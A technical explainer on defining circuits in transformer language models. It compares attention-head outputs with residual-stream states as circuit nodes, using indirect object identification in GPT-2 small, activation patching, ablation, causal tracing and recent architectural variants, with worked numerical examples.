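# Attention-head outputs as units for defining circuits in transformer language models

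## Circuits, attention heads and the residual stream

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a trained model, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. For language models, the network is nearly always a transformer. A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for every word or word fragment of its input, and builds it up by adding the outputs of many small units, including the attention heads. Anyone looking for a circuit in a transformer must first decide what its parts are. They could be states of the residual stream or the outputs that the units add to it, and researchers have tried both. The two choices lead to different experiments, and a finding about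 one kind of part does not necessarily apply to the other.

### The running example

Much of this literature returns to one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, which occurs only once in the prompt, while the subject, "John", occurs twice. A short rule that collects the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the other gets this right every time. Wang and colleagues wanted to find out whether the model does anything like this internally.

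The prompts come from 15 templates, filled in with first names from a list of 100 and places and objects from hand-made lists. Each template has two versions, one with the indirect object as the first name and one with it as the second, so a model that always repeated the first name would often fail.

A language model's output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one:

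$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. A logit difference is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so a value of 3.56 means the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to other continuations. The logit difference is unaffected by those continuations and by anything that raises both names' logits equally. A circuit that scores well on this metric therefore accounts for the choice between Mary and John, but may play no part in making the model expect a name there.

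### One prompt through the model

GPT-2 small is a decoder-only transformer, which means it processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into 14 tokens (13 words and a comma). For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, called the token embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position.

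Twelve layers follow, each consisting of an attention layer with 12 heads and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. The notation for heads below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), with the usual scaling by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$ added. In GPT-2 small, $d_h$ is 64. Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer normalisation, a rescaling that precedes every attention layer and MLP. Each head has its own matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which stay fixed after training.

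- The query is the vector with which position $i$ selects among positions: $q_i = W_Q x_i$.
- The key is the vector that position $j$ holds out for queries to match: $k_j = W_K x_j$.
- The value is the content that position $j$ can pass on: $v_j = W_V x_j$.
- The attention pattern gives the weight of position $j$ for position $i$, with $j$ never later than $i$: $A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})$.

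The attention weights for one position add up to 1. The head uses them to compute its head vector, the weighted sum of values $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Multiplying this vector by the output matrix gives the head output $W_O z_i$, which again has 768 numbers.

If a head's query at the last token of the example, "to", matches the key at "Mary" far better than any other key, nearly all the attention weight falls on "Mary". The head's output is then close to $W_O W_V x_{\text{Mary}}$, a transformed copy of the residual stream at that token. Elhage and colleagues stress that this operation separates cleanly into two parts. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes and in what form it writes that information to the residual stream.

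The attention layer adds the outputs of its 12 heads to the residual stream. The MLP then takes the updated vector, with the attention output already in it, and adds a result of its own. Leaving normalisation out of the notation, one layer does this to the vector $x$ that enters it:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{out}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

An MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention heads move information between tokens. That makes IOI a natural task for studying heads. The vector at "to" initially encodes only that word and its position in the sentence. Any information the model uses there to choose between Mary and John must therefore have come through attention heads, even if MLPs transformed it along the way.

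After the twelfth layer the model normalises the vector at "to" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields the logits. Nothing along the way overwrites the residual stream; every step is an addition. The final vector is therefore a plain sum, with $a_\ell$ for the attention output and $m_\ell$ for the MLP output of layer $\ell$:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

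The sum has 25 terms, or 157 if one counts the heads separately. Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. But one cannot tell from the final vector alone what one head in layer 9 contributed, just as one cannot tell the price of each item from the total of a bill.

### Patching and ablation

An activation is any intermediate value in a run of the model. To find out whether an activation matters, researchers change it and measure the effect on the output. Activation patching does this with a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, in which the crucial information is missing or different. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The first processes the clean prompt and stores its activations.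 The second processes the corrupted prompt. The third repeats the second but replaces one activation with its stored clean value. If the model then gives the clean answer, that activation carried information the corrupted run lacked.

Zhang and Nanda score the effect as the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

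A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Scores in between can be ambiguous. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the clean prompt gives a difference of 3.5 and a corrupted prompt with the names reversed gives −3.5. A patch that brings the difference to 0 scores 0.5, whether it half restores the clean behavior or only removes all information about the names.

Much depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several corruptions of an IOI sentence together with the property that each one isolates. Applied to the running example, three of them look like this:

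| Corrupted prompt | Correct continuation | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Which name is the indirect object, and whether it comes first or second |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Which name is the indirect object; it still comes first |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | No single one | All the names, and the fact that one of them recurs |

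Zhang and Nanda used the first kind, Wang and colleagues the third. If a head's output signaled only that some name had occurred before, patching it would change nothing under either of the first two corruptions, because those prompts also repeat a name. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in the task. A circuit is always specific to one contrast between prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the altered prompt largely defines the task, and this seems right for IOI.

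Patching can go in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising and noising. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activations are necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third requires both inputs, denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour and noising A does no damage. A null result in one direction is thus weak evidence that a component is not involved.

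Ablation removes the information in an activation by replacing it, and methods differ in what they replace it with. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results. They suspected that later parts of the model rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing also removes. They switched to mean ablation, which substitutes an average over a reference set of prompts, in their case prompts with three unrelated names, like the last row of the table. If a head copies the name "Mary" to the last position, its average output over such prompts can still indicate that a name is due, but no longer which one. They averaged separately for each template because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

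The remaining common method takes the value from another input, so that the head outputs, say, "Alice". If that input is the matched corrupted prompt, this is the same operation as noising. Mueller and colleagues adopt this method, and cite the argument that it gives the component only values that the model really produces, whereas zeros or an average of many vectors may not be such values. Its drawback is that it adds false information as well as removing true information. No single method has prevailed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, still use zero ablation for their main experiments, and report that their conclusions also hold under mean ablation.

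### What a circuit is made of

These tools make the definition of a circuit precise enough to test. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in the forward pass, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To run it, one ablates every node outside it and reads the resulting logits. Later authors often select edges instead of nodes. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) defines circuit search as finding a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per edge. A one keeps the clean contribution along that edge, and a zero replaces it with the contribution from the corrupted prompt.

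An edge here is the contribution of one node's output to another node's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, the output of a head in layer 2 is still a term in the input of a head in layer 9, so the two share an edge. An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so one earlier component can connect to it by three edges. Distinguishing these edges is useful because an earlier head can, through the query edge, change where a later head attends without changing the content that the later head copies.

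GPT-2 small has 156 components in this sense (144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks). Li and Subramani count between 234 and 1,188 in the five models they examine, the largest of which has about four billion parameters. Such graphs are appealing partly because they have a manageable number of nodes. The number grows when position matters. Wang and colleagues treat a head at two different tokens as two nodes, so the 14-token example has 2,016 candidate nodes among the heads alone.

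In an older sense of "circuit", the nodes are features, which are meaningful directions in a model's internal space. Olah and colleagues used the word this way for image models in *Zoom In* (2020), and Wang and colleagues note that their own definition is coarser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts a head, which exists in the architecture whether or not anyone understands it, with a feature, which is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses. One head may take part in several features. Researchers still study finer-grained circuits, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), where the nodes are individual MLP neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

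Researchers who leave features aside still disagree about what the nodes should be. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, reverse the graph of Wang and colleagues by treating the states of the residual stream as nodes, and the heads and MLPs as edges that lead from one state to the next. They also ran GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, using a method that estimates how much each edge contributes to the state it feeds, without patching. The edges it kept belonged mostly to heads that Wang and colleagues had already found, along with several generic heads that are active whether or not the prompt poses the IOI task.

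Whether a circuit's nodes are states of the residual stream or the outputs that components add to it affects what a successful experiment is evidence for. Replacing a head output changes one term of a sum, whereas replacing a residual-stream site (the value of the stream at one layer boundary and one token) changes every term the model has added there so far, including the embedding. The example prompt has 182 such sites, from 13 boundaries and 14 tokens. Patching the last one, at "to" after layer 12, would fully restore the clean answer on any task without identifying a mechanism, because the logits depend on nothing else.

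## How an attention layer's output splits into head outputs

An experiment that replaces one head's output assumes that the head has an output of its own. In the usual description of an attention layer, heads have no separate outputs. The layer concatenates the vectors of all heads, multiplies the result by a single output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's vector by its own part of the matrix and adding up the products gives the same result. Head-level circuits depend on this identity, which is exact in a standard transformer, although several features of real models limit how it can be used.

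### The identity, with numbers

Take a layer with $H$ heads and cut its output matrix $W_O$ into $H$ vertical slices, each with as many columns as a head vector has entries. Then

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ \vdots \\ z^H \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^H \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ \vdots \\ z^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z^h$$

This is the rule for multiplying matrices in blocks. The columns in head 1's slice multiply only the entries of $z^1$, so nothing from another head gets mixed in. In GPT-2 small, the whole matrix is 768 by 768, and each of the 12 slices is 768 by 64.

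For a case small enough to check by hand, let there be two heads of width 2 and a residual stream of width 4. At some position the head vectors are $z^1 = (2, 1)$ and $z^2 = (1, 3)$, and the output matrix is

$$W_O = \left[\begin{array}{rr|rr} 1 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{array}\right]$$

Multiplying the stacked vector $(2, 1, 1, 3)$ by the whole matrix gives $(4, 4, 0, 3)$. The left slice maps $z^1$ to $(2, 1, 3, -1)$ and the right slice maps $z^2$ to $(2, 3, -3, 4)$, and these two head outputs add up to the same $(4, 4, 0, 3)$. In the third coordinate, the head outputs are 3 and −3, so the layer adds nothing there.

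Programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication is more efficient than several small ones. The head outputs are still well defined, even if the program never computes them separately.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

Writing out the head vector as a weighted sum of values gives the output of one head at position $i$:

$$W_O^h z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h \, W_O^h W_V^h \, x_j$$

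The value and output matrices occur only as a product, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The query and key matrices also occur only as a product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, because the score that goes into the softmax is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ up to scaling. Two matrices therefore describe a head, $W_{QK}$ for where it attends and $W_{OV}$ for what it writes.

Both matrices are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, but their rank is at most 64, so a head can pass on content from at most 64 dimensions of the stream and write to at most 64. Nobody runs a model in this form, because the product $W_{OV}$ has 589,824 entries while its two factors together have only 98,304.

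The separation affects a model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the current word, "in" or "at", affects only how much the head attends to "keep", and $W_{OV}$ promotes the same continuations in both cases.

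The softmax makes the attention pattern a nonlinear function of the input, but everything after it is linear, apart from normalisation. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once to record all attention patterns and then again with those patterns held fixed. For an attention-only model without normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so one can trace each head's share exactly. But because the patterns are fixed, the second run can't show how changing an earlier head's output would affect where a later head attends.

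Everything a head writes also counts as that head's output, wherever the content came from. When one head copies information to a position and a later head copies it onward, they form what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head, with pattern $A^{2}A^{1}$ and matrix $W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$. In the sum over head outputs, this contribution appears only in the second head's term.

### Biases

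GPT-2 adds a constant vector, the output bias $b_O$, after multiplying by the output matrix. If the bias in the small example were $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, the layer would add $(5, 4, 0, 3)$ to the stream, and the extra 1 would come from neither head. One can list the bias as a separate term or divide it among the heads, but any division is arbitrary. The choice doesn't affect patching, because the bias is the same in the clean and the corrupted run.

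GPT-2 also has a bias on the values, and each head has its own part of it, $b_V^h$. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so $b_V^h$ enters the head vector in full regardless of which positions the head attends to. Each head's output therefore includes a constant $W_O^h b_V^h$, which is part of the offset that zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps.

### Normalisation before each reader

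Before a head, an MLP or the unembedding matrix reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. If the stream is a sum of contributions $c_k$, with $\bar{c}_k$ for the mean entry of each, the result is

$$\text{LN}(x) = \sum_k \gamma \odot \frac{c_k - \bar{c}_k}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

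where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and one can fold the gain and bias into the matrix that comes next. The division is the difficulty. The number $\sigma(x)$ depends on every term in the stream at once, so the effect of a head output on a later component depends on what everything else has written at that position.

The standard remedy is to record $\sigma(x)$ in the original run and treat it as a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, follows Elhage and colleagues in doing this, because for a fixed input the remaining scale factor only reweights the contributions. With the scale frozen, each head has a definite share of the logit difference, and the shares add up exactly. The scale cannot change how heads rank on the same prompt when the same later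 component reads their outputs, since it is common to all of them. Elhage and colleagues concede that paths through different normalisation steps are harder to compare.

Freezing the scale leaves out how it would change when a contribution is removed. Suppose a head output has length 3 and the rest of the stream has length 4. If the two are orthogonal and both have mean zero, the total has length 5. If one removes the head and keeps the old scale, the rest reaches the component that reads the stream at 4/5 of the normal length. The real model would recompute the scale and restore the full length, making every remaining contribution a quarter larger than it is under the frozen scale. The discrepancy should usually be minor for one head among the 157 terms in GPT-2 small, but it could be much larger when an experimenter ablates everything outside a small circuit.

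### Shared keys and values

Many models newer than GPT-2 use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. For example, the 15-billion-parameter baseline in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 32 query heads but only four key-value heads, so eight query heads share each key-value head. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and its own slice of the output matrix, so the layer's output is a sum of 32 head outputs.

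The heads are less independent on the input side. Heads in the same group share $W_V$, so they can only pass on content from the same dimensions of the stream, though they can collect it from different tokens and write it in different directions. Patching a query affects one head, whereas patching a key or value affects all eight in the group. A circuit drawn with separate query, key and value edges has 32 query inputs in such a layer, but only four key inputs and four value inputs.

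### Normalisation after the heads

To stabilise training, some models normalise the attention output again before adding it to the stream. This is called sandwich normalisation. In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a 48-layer model trained at a high learning rate reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 9.195 without it and 7.407 with it.

This is worse for the decomposition than normalisation before a reader, because the scale now depends on the other heads in the same layer. In the earlier small example, without the bias, the layer's output is $(4, 4, 0, 3)$, and the root mean square of its entries is about 3.20. Dividing by this scale reduces head 1's contribution to the first coordinate from 2 to 0.62. Without head 2, the layer's output would be $(2, 1, 3, -1)$, the divisor would fall to 1.94, and the same head vector would contribute 1.03. To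 find what a head adds to the stream, one has to divide the raw product $W_O^h z^h$ by the layer's scale and apply the learned gain. That scale holds only for one input with all heads in place. If a model instead normalises each head vector separately before stacking, as another variant of Qiu and colleagues does, the scale depends only on that head.

### The coordinates of a head vector

In a standard model, a single entry of a head vector, such as the 17th, has no meaning of its own, because the entries can change without affecting what the model computes from them. For any invertible matrix $R$, one can replace $W_V^h$ with $RW_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ with $W_O^h R^{-1}$. The head vector becomes $Rz^h$, but the head output and all the model's predictions stay the same. If $R$ is a quarter turn, $z^1 = (2, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 2)$, and the altered slice $W_O^1 R^{-1}$ still produces $(2, 1, 3, -1)$.

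Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the head vector has no privileged basis. The same is true of queries, keys, values, head outputs and the residual stream. Attention patterns do have one, because each entry refers to a specific pair of tokens. A claim about a head vector should therefore be about a direction or a subspace, together with the matrix that multiplies the vector.

### Recent changes to the architecture

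Newer designs alter either the heads or the way in which layers combine. In gated attention the model multiplies each head vector by a gate, a number or vector between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current position's input. The layer's output becomes

$$\sum_h W_O^h \left( g^h(x_i) \odot z_i^h \right)$$

so the sum over head outputs holds exactly, provided that one counts the gate as part of the head. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants and got the best results from gating at this point, with perplexity falling from 6.026 to 5.761. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a simpler form with one scalar gate per head, and *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) also gates each head before the output matrix.

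The attention pattern alone is a poor guide to what a gated head does. In the models of Qiu and colleagues, the average gate value was 0.116 with one gate per coordinate and 0.172 with one per head, so a head can attend strongly to "Mary" and still write very little. Gating does make attention patterns less confusing in one way, because it nearly eliminates the attention that heads place on the first token regardless of what it is. That share was 46.7% in their ungated baseline and 4.8% in the gated model. Earlier components can affect a head through its gate as well as its query, key and value, so a circuit definition has to account for the gate. Gates that act on each coordinate separately should also remove the freedom to rotate the head vector, because a rotation does not commute with the gate, and single coordinates might then carry meaning.

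Latent attention, which Barez and colleagues mention as a feature of DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3, compresses the vector at each token into a shorter latent vector. Each head derives its values and the main part of its keys from this latent vector. The head vectors still pass through separate slices of an output matrix, so the layer's output is still the sum of the head outputs. As with grouped queries, the difference is on the input side, but more heads share the same input, so a patch to the latent vector reaches every head in the layer.

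Hyper-connections change the residual stream itself. The model keeps several parallel streams, typically four, and learned matrices control how layers use them. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the update as

$$x_{l+1} = H_l^{\text{res}} x_l + (H_l^{\text{post}})^\top F(H_l^{\text{pre}} x_l)$$

Here $H^{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F$, $H^{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams. A head output passes through one $H^{\text{post}}$ and every intervening $H^{\text{res}}$ before it reaches a later layer. All these operations are linear, so the state is still a sum over head outputs, but each output now has one coefficient per stream instead of a fixed coefficient of 1. The coefficients depend on the input. Heads in the same layer share them, so comparisons within a layer remain straightforward.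 Between layers, the coefficients can differ greatly. Xie and colleagues measured amplification factors of up to 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model with unrestricted mixing.

Their own version requires the entries of $H^{\text{res}}$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1. Later mixing can therefore move a contribution between streams but doesn't change its total across them. Large models have since adopted this version, including those described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

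One can analyse such a model by freezing its mixing matrices, much as one freezes the normalisation scale. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) did this with a four-stream model of 781 million parameters, zeroing two streams at a time and then restoring one. After streams 0 and 1 were zeroed, restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the damage to the model's predictions on average, and restoring stream 1 undid 59%. These results indicate that the streams are not interchangeable and that it matters which of them a head output ends up in. The experiment intervened on streams rather than heads, so it does not show how well head-level circuits work in this architecture.

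*Depth Memory* (2026) describes hyper-connections as an implicit way of mixing the outputs of different layers. Attention Residuals do this explicitly. As *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) sets out the method, the input to layer $l$ is a weighted sum over earlier sources:

$$\hat{h}_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i \to l} \, s_i$$

The weights $\alpha_{i \to l}$ come from a softmax over a learned score for each source. If $s_i$ is an attention layer's output, it equals the sum of its head outputs, so each head output reaches layer $l$ with weight $\alpha_{i \to l}$. Each layer's input can still be decomposed, but the layers no longer share one residual stream. The same head output might have a large weight in one layer and almost none in the next. The decomposition is an exact sum only if the weights are held fixed, because they depend on the sources. Altering one head can change the weight of its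 own layer and, through the softmax, the weights of all the others.

Keeping every earlier output available takes a lot of computing resources, so *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a block version that groups consecutive outputs into summaries. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of four attention and four feed-forward layers. Within a block, outputs add up as usual, and later layers give the finished block a single weight.

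### Whole layers instead of heads

Taking each layer's whole attention output as the unit avoids some of these complications. This output includes the output bias, so the bias doesn't have to be divided among heads. With sandwich normalisation, it is also the vector that the model adds to the residual stream. This choice still separates attention from the MLPs and each layer from the others, and it reduces the 144 heads of GPT-2 small to 12 nodes. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used whole attention blocks to study a two-layer transformer that predicts sequences of random states. Their graph has six nodes (the input, two attention blocks, two MLPs and the readout), with separate edges for queries, keys and values. By replacing the vector on one edge at a time with its average, they traced four circuits, one for each strategy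 that the model adopts under different training conditions.

The output of a layer with many heads does not show which tokens the information came from or any division of work between heads, because it combines the results of one attention pattern per head. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer, two heads, no MLPs and no normalisation on a symbolic version of the IOI task, with six names and 60 possible sequences. The two-head model answered all 60 correctly, while a model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5.

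With two heads, the first head's output pointed mostly in the direction of the correct name plus the incorrect name, and the second head's output mostly in the direction of the correct name minus the incorrect name. Their sum roughly cancels the incorrect name. Someone who saw only the layer's total output would find a vector that favours the correct name and might conclude that the layer simply copies it. Adhikari notes that the split is imperfect, since the second head's output also has a component in the direction of the correct name plus the incorrect name.

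The individual head vectors can sometimes be recovered from the layer's total output. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads have 64 dimensions each, which together equal the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so the output matrix is square. If it is invertible, subtracting the bias from the layer's output and multiplying by the inverse matrix recovers all 12 head vectors. This fails in models whose heads are together wider than the stream, because different sets of head vectors can give the same total. It also fails for the residual stream after several layers, where many heads and MLPs share the same 768 dimensions.

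## What a residual-stream site holds and what patching it shows

The vector at a residual-stream site is a sum like the final vector, but it stops at the site's layer. After layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the sum has 79 terms, counting each head separately, and patching the site replaces all 79. If the patch restores the clean answer, the clean vector contained the information the rest of the model needed, but that information could have come from any of the 79 terms. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a milder version of this problem for single components. A head's clean output is computed from clean inputs, so it already reflects what earlier components computed. But it carries only what the head took from its input, whereas the site holds the whole sum.

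### Persistence and crowding

Elhage and colleagues note that, because layers only add to the stream, information persists in it unless a later layer deletes it by writing the negative of what is there. They saw hints of such deletion in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and in heads that attend mainly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read. Without such deletion, information that a head writes in layer 3 is still in the stream at layer 10, even if the layers in between don't use it.

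The stream also has to carry information between far more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in later layers. All communication between the two groups must pass through the stream. Elhage and colleagues call such states "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret. This is a major reason they prefer to study the connections between pairs of components, by multiplying the output weights of one with the input weights of the other.

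### A worked example

A model small enough to calculate by hand shows how patching a site differs from patching a head. Let the stream be a single number at a single position, with no normalisation. It starts at $t$, which is 1 for the clean input and 0 for the corrupted one. Head A adds $2t$. Head B then reads the stream and adds a copy of it, so the stream goes from $t$ to $3t$ to $6t$. The clean output is 6 and the corrupted output is 0. Restoring one clean value in the corrupted run gives these results:

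| Clean value put into the corrupted run | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before A | 6 | 100% |
| Stream after A | 6 | 100% |
| Stream after B | 6 | 100% |
| Output of A only | 4 | 67% |
| Output of B only | 3 | 50% |

Restoring A's output adds 2 to a stream that is otherwise 0. This 2 reaches the output through the direct edge, and B reads it and adds another 2, for a total of 4. The missing 2 comes from the original $t$, half directly and half through B. Restoring the stream after A restores both $t$ and A's contribution, so the site scores 100% even though A accounts for only two thirds of the output.

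The two heads' scores add up to 117%. B's clean output is 3, of which 2 is a copy of what A wrote, so the path from A through B counts in both experiments. Separating the paths requires patching edges. Restoring only the edge from A to the output, while B still reads the corrupted stream, gives an output of 2, or 33%.

All three sites score 100%, so their scores don't show where in the model the computation happens. If ten more layers followed and added nothing, their sites would also score 100%. A run of high scores along one token reflects information persisting in the residual stream and is not evidence of a chain of processing steps.

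### Maps over tokens and layers

Some results of patching residual sites are certain before the experiment starts. In a standard transformer, restoring the stream at every position after any one layer gives exactly the clean output, because the later layers have no other input. (This would fail in a model with Attention Residuals, where later layers also read earlier outputs separately.) The results at two single sites are just as predictable. If the corrupted prompt differs from the running example only in the second "John", which becomes "Mary", restoring the stream at that token before the first layer turns the prompt back into the clean one. The other site, mentioned earlier, is the one at "to" after the last layer.

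The sites between these two are the most informative. In a typical map of scores, sites at the altered token score high for a number of layers and then fade, while sites at the last token start to score high. The depth at which this happens shows roughly where attention heads move the information. Mapping 182 sites takes far fewer runs than testing 2,016 combinations of head and position, and the experimenter need not guess whether heads or MLPs wrote the information. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream, moving on to finer units, and then using path patching to find out which components interact.

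A site can score low even if it holds the relevant information. After the last layer, for example, every site except the one at the last token, "to", scores zero because no layer remains to move its contents there. The name "John" may well still be in the stream at its own token. A high score therefore requires both that the site holds the information and that the rest of the model uses it from there, and a low score can mean that either condition fails.

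### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) published the best-known maps of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, retrieves facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They used 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restored one activation at a time. They called this method causal tracing; in the terms used here, it is denoising with noise in place of a second prompt.

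The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one residual site in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average. Late-layer sites at the last token of the prompt also scored high, which Meng and colleagues considered unsurprising, but the earlier site at the subject was a new finding. Sometimes an earlier token of the subject's name mattered instead of the last one, as with "Mitsubishi" in a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

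To find out which components had written the information, they restored the outputs of attention layers and MLPs. Restoring a single output usually had a negligible effect, so they restored runs of ten consecutive layers. At the last subject token, ten MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and ten attention outputs only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention was more important. Restoring the residual stream at a single site thus recovered more than restoring ten MLP outputs, which is expected because the residual stream already sums the contributions of all earlier layers. The comparison between MLPs and attention is fairer, since both involve ten layers, but it can't show which of the ten matter.

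To study what happens after a site, they also restored the stream at the subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Sites in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while sites in higher layers kept most of theirs. Doing the same with attention produced no such change. In the small example above, holding B at its corrupted output of 0 while restoring the stream after A gives 3 instead of 6, so half of the site's effect passes through B. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve the fact from an encoding of the subject. The map of residual sites alone would not support this conclusion, because it would look much the same if the fact had already been in the stream before those MLPs ran.

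Heimersheim and Nanda note that few researchers still use random noise for corruption, partly because the results are very sensitive to its strength. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses it, on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and again restores a window of layers because each layer contributes little.

### Features of the stream as nodes

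Residual states can also be nodes in a circuit if one breaks them down further. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual states of every layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder rewrites an activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

The $v_i$ are the learned directions, the $f_i(x)$ are their strengths, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, or what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. This error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues included both the features and the errors as nodes in the graph, so no part of the activation was left out. They estimated each node's effect by averaging gradients at ten intermediate points, because the simpler one-step estimate is not accurate enough for early residual states.

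Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, such as whether "do" or "does" should follow "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. This comparison favours the features somewhat, since one error node can carry information in many dimensions. They therefore repeated the test without the error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP output errors did limited damage, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model.

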